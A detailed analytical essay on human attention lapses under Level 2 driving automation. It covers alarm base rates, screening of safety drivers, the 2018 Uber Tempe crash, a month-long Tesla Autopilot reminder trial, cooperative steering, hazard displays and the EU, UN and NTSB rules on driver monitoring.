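When lapses are rare, better sensitivity hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. At a base rate of 1%, catching every lapse would raise that share only from 16% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 66%.

The 1% is an assumption, because on-road studies have mostly recorded what drivers were doing, not whether they could have responded in time. The base rate must also differ a great deal between drivers. With a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be right for a driver who lapses in one window in ten, but almost all would be wrong for a driver who lapses in one window in 1,000, which gives the drivers who need the system least the most reason to dislike it.

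Base rates affect judgements about people in the same way. In the Volvo crash-prediction study, the combined rule was right for 20 of the 24 drivers it flagged. If only one driver in 20 were likely to miss the object, a rule with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would be right for about 29% of the drivers it flagged.

### Why crashes are harder to predict than lapses

Most lapses end harmlessly because a crash of this kind happens only if the car fails to handle a hazard during the lapse. At 70 mph, a car covers about a fifth of a mile in ten seconds. If the driver has to deal with a hazard once every 5,000 miles, about one in 25,000 ten-second windows contains a hazard. Assuming hazards are no more likely during a lapse than at other times, even a perfect lapse detector would give about 25,000 alarms for each one that coincided with a hazard. The detector whose alarms were correct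 16% of the time would give about 155,000.

Lapses are still worth responding to, since a chime is only a small burden. But it would be unreasonable to treat an alarm as a prediction that the driver will crash, or a year without a crash as proof that the driver monitored well.

Researchers met the same difficulty in the debate on accident proneness, the idea that some people are persistently more likely than others to have accidents. Chance also produces repeated accidents, so they don't prove that a person is accident-prone. If 10,000 drivers had identical risks and each averaged one crash in ten years, about 47 of them would have two or more crashes in a single year by chance.

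*Accident proneness, does it exist?* (2007), a review and meta-analysis, found that more people in the general population had repeated accidents than chance would produce, and concluded that accident proneness exists. It could not estimate how common accident proneness is, because researchers had defined it in too many different ways. Complacency research has a similar problem with inconsistent definitions.

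High-risk drivers can be hard to identify, and removing them may not prevent most crashes. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 drivers have three times the risk of the rest, with the same number of crashes overall. The number of drivers with repeated crashes rises only from 47 to about 56. In a given year, 78% of the high-risk drivers have no crash, and the other drivers account for three-quarters of all crashes. Taking the whole high-risk group off the road would therefore prevent at most a quarter of the crashes, even if a test identified the group perfectly.

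Much of the older research also started with accident records and then looked for differences between drivers. For example, researchers who already knew which Canadian taxi drivers had high or low accident rates compared their personalities, and claimed that the accident-prone drivers had been intolerant of authority since early childhood. Later work has linked accident records to personality and to self-reported driving habits, but often weakly. If a predictor had a correlation of 0.1 with risk, flagging the 100 people it rated riskiest out of 1,000 would find about 13 of the 100 who were actually riskiest, only slightly more than the 10 expected by chance.

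### Testing a predictor before using it

Nobody should lose a job or a licence because of a test that has worked only on imagined scenarios. To validate a test, researchers would have to fix the cut-off in advance, score new drivers whose data weren't used to devise the test, and do so before any failure. They would then see how those drivers monitor on real roads. Researchers who try many measures also risk choosing a useless one. If they test 20 useless measures, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

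To estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would also need about 61 drivers who miss a failure. If a quarter of drivers miss a staged failure, that means testing about 245 people. At one missed hazard every 50,000 miles, waiting for 61 natural misses would take about three million miles of driving. Staging failures in traffic would be dangerous, so it is probably most practical to measure monitoring on public roads and test the same drivers' responses on a track.

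Small samples leave the benefits of screening very uncertain. If a study of 100 drivers finds a correlation of 0.42, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.57. An employer who rejected the tenth of drivers with the highest predicted risk could be right about as few as 19 or as many as 37 of every 100 people rejected.

Another problem is *range restriction*, which weakens a correlation when the people in a study are too alike. If danger makes nearly everyone monitor more on real roads, the questionnaire will be less useful there than it seemed. But range restriction can also make a useful test look poor. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.42 and a company hires only the half with the better scores, the correlation among those it hires falls to about 0.27, so a company that studied only its own staff would underestimate how useful the test had been.

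Brady and colleagues complain that automation researchers often use very short personality questionnaires, some with only ten items, and fail to report how reliable they are. They think such poor measurement almost certainly weakens the correlations, so the true correlation between conscientiousness and monitoring may be somewhat higher than 0.19.

Faking would instead lower the share of applicants who are rejected. Merritt and colleagues' respondents had nothing to gain by lying, but job applicants have a reason to lie, and they can easily guess the right answer to a question about whether monitoring a machine is a waste of time. Suppose an employer sets its cut-off from honest volunteers' scores. If applicants then make themselves look better by half a standard deviation, the share over the cut-off falls from 10% to about 4%. If some applicants exaggerate more than others, the employer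 also rejects the most candid ones.

A monitoring test is harder to fake, but people can practise for it. Someone who has taken it a few times may have learned where and how often the signals appear, and could pass without being any better at watching a road. The employer would need several versions of the test and separate norms for people who have taken it before. Brady and colleagues note that such tests are available commercially, but little research has directly tied them to performance with autonomous systems.

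### The safety driver in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that ordinary hiring checks reveal little about how well a person will monitor an automated car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how, on the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was using the car to test a self-driving system and paid an operator to supervise it. The system was not Level 2, because Uber meant it to eventually need no supervision, but the operator's job was much like a Level 2 driver's.

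The sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and rely on the operator to intervene. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

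The operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the entire trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds.

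On paper, the Uber operator was a good choice. Uber required its operators to be at least 21, to have one to three years' driving experience, and to have no more than three minor traffic violations in the previous three years, with stricter limits on worse offences. She completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that covered jaywalking pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times with the system on, had never been reprimanded, and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

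None of this measured monitoring. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. After 73 runs without a crash, the crash risk could still be as high as 4% per run, at 95% confidence.

A complacency questionnaire might not have identified her either. The NTSB calls her long look down "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and describes such distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule against phones may still give sensible answers about the importance of watching the road.

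Uber had much better evidence on video, from cameras facing its operators. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. We can't work out a base rate from these cases because the checks were infrequent and selective.

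The job had also changed about five months before the crash, when Uber removed the second operator, who had recorded unusual events while the first watched the road. The remaining operator had to do both. Brady and colleagues found that conscientious people did better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking (a correlation of −0.07), so operators hired for their conscientiousness might have been less suited to the new job than to the old one.

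The NTSB concentrated on oversight and made no recommendation to improve how operators are selected. It ruled out the operator's driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety reports, and that the agency check whether the developers' plans for monitoring operators' engagement are adequate. It also recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests. Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

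### Screening safety drivers after Tempe

In the same month as the NTSB's report, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published advice on choosing test drivers (AVSC, 2019). It recommends at least three years' driving experience, three years without a serious moving violation, a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. It also asks companies to use interviews and questionnaires to find people with a "safety mindset", who like new technology but are "not naively confident" in it and expect it to fail.

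The interviews in effect screen for complacency, but AVSC does not name a questionnaire, set a pass mark or cite evidence that the interviews identify people who monitor better. Applicants can also read the document and learn what to say.

Most of AVSC's other advice would help even if a company chose its drivers badly. It includes a 15-minute break after every two hours with the system on, two people in the car during early testing, a ban on personal devices, and either live attention alerts or regular reviews of the recordings. AVSC adds that monitoring the driver may become more important as the technology improves and incidents become rarer. The advice covers test vehicles meant to drive themselves and explicitly excludes Level 2.

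At least one developer of self-driving cars, Argo AI, had the certification body TÜV SÜD audit how it selected, trained and supervised its test drivers, according to a 2021 notice from AVSC. An audit can confirm that a company has sound procedures and follows them, but someone would have to compare applicants' scores with how well they later watched the road to learn whether those procedures select good monitors.

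### Where a weak test could be worth using

The case for screening is strongest in hiring, because a company with twice as many applicants as jobs has to reject half of them anyway. If it hires the half with the better scores, and the correlation really is 0.42, about 4% of its new operators will be among the worst tenth of applicants at monitoring, compared with 10% if it chooses at random. That is a useful reduction from a short questionnaire, and it helps protect pedestrians, who never agreed to take part in a test. But the company can also film new operators at work for a few weeks, and it should learn more from that than from any questionnaire.

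Licensing the public to use Level 2 systems is much harder to justify. Among a million motorists, a rule that barred the tenth predicted to be riskiest would wrongly bar about 72,000 people and miss as many of the drivers who monitor worst. Those barred would still drive manually, and some might be no safer. Requiring everyone to show that they understand the system's limits would make more sense, although it would do little to stop people who understand them and look away anyway.

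An insurer only needs to predict the average risk of a group of drivers. Suppose the tenth of drivers who monitor worst have three times the crash risk of everyone else. The tenth of customers with the riskiest scores would then have about a third more crashes than the other customers, and the insurer could charge them a third more without losing money. But 72% of those paying extra would be no riskier than an ordinary driver. The higher price would also give everyone a strong reason to fake their answers.

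Mistakes matter least when the predictor is used to choose whom to train, because a person flagged by mistake loses only an hour or so. With 100 places for 1,000 drivers, selecting by questionnaire would include 28 of the worst monitors, compared with 10 by lottery. This is worth doing only if places are scarce and the training works. It is doubtful that the training works, since extra training made little apparent difference to who crashed in the Volvo experiments. If the training is cheap and does work, it would be simpler to give it to everyone.

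### Fairness and privacy

One objection to screening is that it penalises people for something they have not done and, in most cases, are no more likely to do than many of those who pass. A driver accused of looking at a phone can dispute the recording, but an applicant whom a questionnaire classes as complacent can disprove that only by doing the job.

A screening test may also make more errors for some groups than for others. Fluid intelligence was Brady and colleagues' best predictor of monitoring, but a reasoning test can underrate people who are working in a second language or have a disability that slows their answers. A boredom or attention test could exclude people with attention disorders who have learned to manage them well. Before claiming that a test was fair, an employer would have to compare error rates between groups as well as average scores. This requires even larger samples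 than validating the test for applicants as a whole.

Nobody has yet shown that the questionnaires are better than the methods employers already use to select people. Supporters can argue that those methods are much cruder. A clean driving record did not show that the operator in Tempe would watch the road, and an interviewer's impression of someone's "mindset" could easily be more biased than a standard test. These flaws are a reasonable argument for replacing current methods with better ones.

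Watching what people do at the wheel avoids some of these problems, because drivers can change their behaviour and the evidence is about their own conduct. But it requires more surveillance. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, which draws on AVSC's advice, reminds testers to follow privacy laws when they collect data. A test vehicle's operator is at work and can know about the camera from the start. A camera in a family car may also record children, passengers and private conversations for as long as the family owns the car.

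The purpose of the recording matters too. Uber told investigators that it used its new cameras for coaching. If an insurer or licensing authority could obtain similar footage from private cars, drivers, including those who most need the alerts, would have good reason to cover the lens.

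## What happens when cars act on signs of inattention

A screening test that wrongly flags an applicant can cost that person a job, but a car that wrongly flags a driver only makes a noise. A predictor too weak to judge people might therefore still be good enough to trigger an alert. Suppose a share *p* of alerts is correct, each correct alert prevents harm worth *B* on average, and each mistaken one costs *C*. Alerts then do more good than harm if

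*B* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a detector's alarms are correct 16% of the time, *B* has to be more than about five times *C* for alerts to be worthwhile. Most lapses are harmless, so *B* is much smaller than the cost of a crash. If one lapse in 25,000 coincides with a hazard and would end in a crash costing $1 million, *B* is $40, and a needless alert has to cost less than about $7.60. Most drivers would probably put the cost of a chime well below that.

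However, this assumes that an alert ends the lapse and that knowing about the alerts doesn't change how drivers behave the rest of the time, both of which are doubtful.

### A month of reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car measured attention only by the force the driver applied to the steering wheel. If it sensed too little, it displayed a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, it added tones, then slowed down and switched off automated steering for the rest of the trip (a lockout).

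The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the silent first stage. The rates in the table are estimates from a statistical model, while the lockouts are counts.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
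| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, first-stage reminders were 26% more frequent than in the first week, while escalated reminders were 64% less frequent. The estimate for escalated reminders is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is a fall of 23% to 83%), but the direction is fairly clear. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the reminders worked and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. Drivers did what the car required soon enough to prevent escalation, then went back to what they had been doing.

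The rise of 26% probably understates the change in drivers' behavior. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of about 80% of the alert sequences in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. If these shares apply to the first-stage reminders, reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while needless reminders to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. Drivers seem to have become better at getting the sensor to detect a hand on the wheel, and more willing to take both hands off.

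The evidence about where drivers looked is weaker. In the periods around first-stage reminders, they spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders in the fourth week than in the first, and 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving. But they also spent 8 points less time looking at the central screen, so the time they spent looking at the road must have changed little. The researchers could not code glances for about a third of these reminders, and they did not analyse the rest of each trip.

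### Ignoring alerts, or learning to live with them

Drivers may stop responding to alerts that come too often, a problem often called alert fatigue. The Autopilot trial showed no sign of this in response times, even though about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers with both hands off took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. But by the fourth week, they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. A month may be too short for alert fatigue to develop, but these drivers were responding to the reminders without becoming more engaged in driving.

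The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it. The average reminder lasted about three seconds, so each one reduced the time spent looking at the road by roughly 0.6 seconds. A sound or vibration would not require the driver to look at a screen.

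In IIHS's summary of the trial, Mueller calls escalating reminders that combine sights and sounds "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The trial is weak evidence for this, since 98% of the reminders ended before any sound played. It also had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to a new car at the same time. In the Pilot Assist trials, some drivers also became more distracted over a month.

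### Lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. Mueller and colleagues consider lockouts an effective deterrent because they became rarer over the month and the driver who caused 12 responded faster over time. Their conclusion is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from that one driver.

It is also unclear whether lockouts caught the least attentive drivers. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminders began. Some of these drivers may have thought they were complying, although they did not respond to the escalating warnings that followed.

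A lockout comes too late to help with an immediate hazard. Escalated sequences lasted 18 seconds on average, and a car at 70 mph travels about a third of a mile in that time. If lockouts help, it is probably because drivers dislike them. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts much worse. Three of the four drivers still tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, perhaps because they did not understand the message. Slowing down in a live traffic lane is also risky, because other cars' Level 2 systems may miss a nearly stationary car on a fast road.

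Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the safeguards to the driver, taking into account how often reminders have come on and how far they have escalated. This seems a good use for a weak predictor. A car could give earlier reminders for a few days to someone who had caused two escalations in a week, and if the prediction was wrong, that person would hear some extra chimes. Alerts could also adapt to the road. The NTSB notes that BlueCruise did not tighten its alert thresholds in the Philadelphia work zone, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower. But nobody seems to have tested whether adaptive alerts make drivers monitor better.

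### Steering sensors and cameras

A steering sensor gives little information about whether the driver is watching the road. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB then recommended that six manufacturers find a better way to measure driver engagement.

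A camera measures something closer to monitoring than a steering sensor does, and the NTSB regards Ford's combination of the two as an improvement on a steering sensor alone. That view is reasonable, but it is based on what the sensors measure rather than on a comparison of results. Both BlueCruise crashes happened in cars with cameras. To compare the two approaches, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers of the same model to one or the other, then record where they looked and how they handled staged hazards.

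### When the alert becomes the standard

Drivers may also come to rely on the monitoring system itself. If the car gives no warning, a driver may reasonably conclude that he is paying enough attention.

Suppose hazards leave a driver three seconds to spare, as in the earlier example, and the car gives an alert after five seconds of looking away. Dan used to look away for ten seconds at a time, so he missed 70% of the hazards that appeared while he was looking away. The alert cuts his looks away to five seconds and his misses to 40%. Priya never used to look away for more than three seconds and missed none. If she learns that the alert comes after five seconds and starts looking away for that long, she will miss 40% too. Assuming both spend the same share of their time looking away, the alert then harms Priya more than it helps Dan. If every driver were like Dan or Priya, the alert would do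 more harm than good if more than 43% were like Priya.

With an alert at three seconds, as in Euro NCAP's criteria, neither driver would miss any of these hazards. But the car would issue more alerts, many of them to drivers who were about to look up anyway.

Nobody has measured how many drivers are like Priya, but such drivers are a realistic possibility. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people learned the timing of attention reminders after fairly brief exposure.

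### Switching it off

If alerts annoy drivers enough, drivers may stop using partial automation. That may not make driving any less safe, since cars with Level 2 automation have not had lower crash rates than similar cars without it. It would be worse if drivers kept the automation and turned off the alerts. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings to Autopilot. The US regulator, NHTSA, found that some of the changes were optional and reversible, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that in April 2024 NHTSA began looking into whether the recall had worked.

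*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) analysed what the 103 Tesla drivers interviewed in 2022 said about why they, or the car, switched the automation off. Drivers mostly talked about the way the car drove. A keyword count found 138 mentions of drivers switching it off because they expected it to fail, 25 of sudden braking, and 17 of frustration and stress. None of the study's 35 categories is specifically about irritation with reminders, although frustration could include it.

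Interviewees made 19 mentions of the car switching the automation off because the driver had failed to monitor it, and six mentions of this happening even though the driver was supervising. These figures count mentions rather than people. Most interviewees were enthusiastic enough to use unfinished software, so more casual owners might be less patient with alerts.

### Sharing the steering

Alerts are meant to bring a driver's attention back after it has lapsed. Another approach is to give the driver some of the work, so that they have less opportunity to stop paying attention. Some Level 2 systems allow *cooperative steering*, where the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane without switching the system off. In others, the driver's steering interrupts the lane centring.

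IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had cooperative systems, while General Motors and Tesla owners did not. Respondents watched videos of driving on an empty road, passing a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, and passing one that had been weaving. They then said what they would do with their hands.

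On the empty road, owners of cooperative systems and other owners gave similar answers. With the steady truck, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to choose hands-free driving, and with the weaving truck they were 48% less likely. These are relative differences, so if 20% of other owners would have driven hands-free when passing the steady truck, for example, 12% of owners of cooperative systems would have done so.

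Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to reactivate the system. Most owners believed their own system was cooperative, whether or not it was, so any effect seems to come more from habit than from knowledge. Ford and Nissan buyers may also differ from Tesla and General Motors buyers in other ways, because people chose their cars, though the two groups' similar answers for the empty road are some evidence against this explanation. A more serious limitation is that the survey recorded only intentions, and the video had already pointed out the weaving truck, which a driver looking at a phone would not notice.

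BlueCruise allows cooperative steering, but this did not prevent either of the crashes the NTSB investigated. The driver in San Antonio was not touching the wheel, and the one in Philadelphia seems to have been resting her forearms on it. The NTSB cites research in which systems that gave way more easily to the driver held the centre of the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers could feel that the steering was imperfect, which discouraged overreliance. The NTSB says this benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. Manufacturers may be reluctant to sell steering that feels worse, even if it keeps people more alert.

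### Displays for silent failures

A car could also show the driver what it has detected, so that an attentive driver can notice what it has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver encountered six hazards that the automation failed to handle, and got no warning. One group had no display. The others saw boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. When the system failed, a box was missing or the path ran into the hazard.

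Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures analysed. The displays had no significant direct effect on how often they did so (p = 0.2), although with 12 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than those without a display, on a scale where the average was 5.2. Seeing the planned path, alone or with the boxes, raised trust by 16 to 21 points from an overall average of about 46.

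Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, because they raised awareness and more aware drivers took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would probably feel more aware than someone who had not. The experiment also included a practice failure and six more in a single drive, so participants had much more reason to look for missing boxes than an owner whose display had been correct for six months.

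The increase in trust is a concern if takeovers do not also improve. A display usually confirms that the system is working, which may teach drivers that they need not check. What the display shows also matters. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles, even those it has detected. A box around a stopped car would therefore give false reassurance, but a planned path running straight through the car might alert a driver who was looking.

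### What the rules require

The European Union has gone furthest in making distraction warnings compulsory. Regulation 2019/2144 requires them, and Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 contains the technical details. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, gives two starting dates: 7 July 2024, which applied only to new models, and 7 July 2026, for all new vehicles in the categories covered. According to the NTSB, the systems must monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction during both manual driving and partial automation.

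UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's engagement and to escalate their warnings if the driver does not respond. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a separate regulation on warnings for prolonged visual distraction, based on the EU's technical rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring systems.

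American buyers can instead consult ratings. Since 2024, IIHS has rated the safeguards in Level 2 systems, including how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and how easily a driver can fool it. IIHS rated 11 systems "poor" in an early round, according to a CarExpert headline. Consumer Reports has its own ratings, and the NTSB found that the two organizations sometimes disagreed about the same vehicle. Neither set of ratings shows that highly rated safeguards prevent crashes.

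In its March 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring systems in all new cars with Level 2 capability. The systems should at least:

- warn about short glances away from the road that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, such as a phone;
- use more than one kind of signal, such as sight and sound, and time the alerts to minimize looking away.

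The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles and to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems that keep drivers engaged.

The NTSB cannot compel any of them to act. In 2020 it recommended that NHTSA develop monitoring standards with SAE and then make them mandatory. SAE showed little interest, and in July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to develop standards alone. NHTSA presented early research that November but had not proposed a standard by the time of the NTSB's report. News searches have found no public response from NHTSA or Ford to the 2026 recommendations, though they may have replied to the NTSB directly.

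### Fewer crashes, or only more looking

None of these studies shows that attention alerts, lockouts, cooperative steering or displays reduce crashes on real roads. Mueller and colleagues did not assess the consequences of the behaviour they recorded, and IIHS says its effect on safety is "hard to measure".

In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers who received reminders and fuller instructions looked at the road more, but 21 of the 76 still hit the object. More looking therefore does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The results don't show whether reminders prevented any crashes, because the car braked by itself for the drivers who received no reminders.

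A small field trial could not show whether the new alerts reduce crashes. Researchers would need about 350 crashes among cars with the old alerts and 280 among cars with the new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. If cars with the old alerts crashed once per million miles, this would take about 700 million miles of driving with the system on, nearly 60,000 times as much as in the Autopilot trial.

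A large manufacturer could manage that in a one-year trial with about 140,000 cars, if owners averaged 5,000 miles a year with the system on. A software update could assign each car at random to one of two alert rules. The manufacturer would also need to know about the crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Tesla, which learns of crashes mostly from data sent by its cars, accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes and to record the alerts the driver received.
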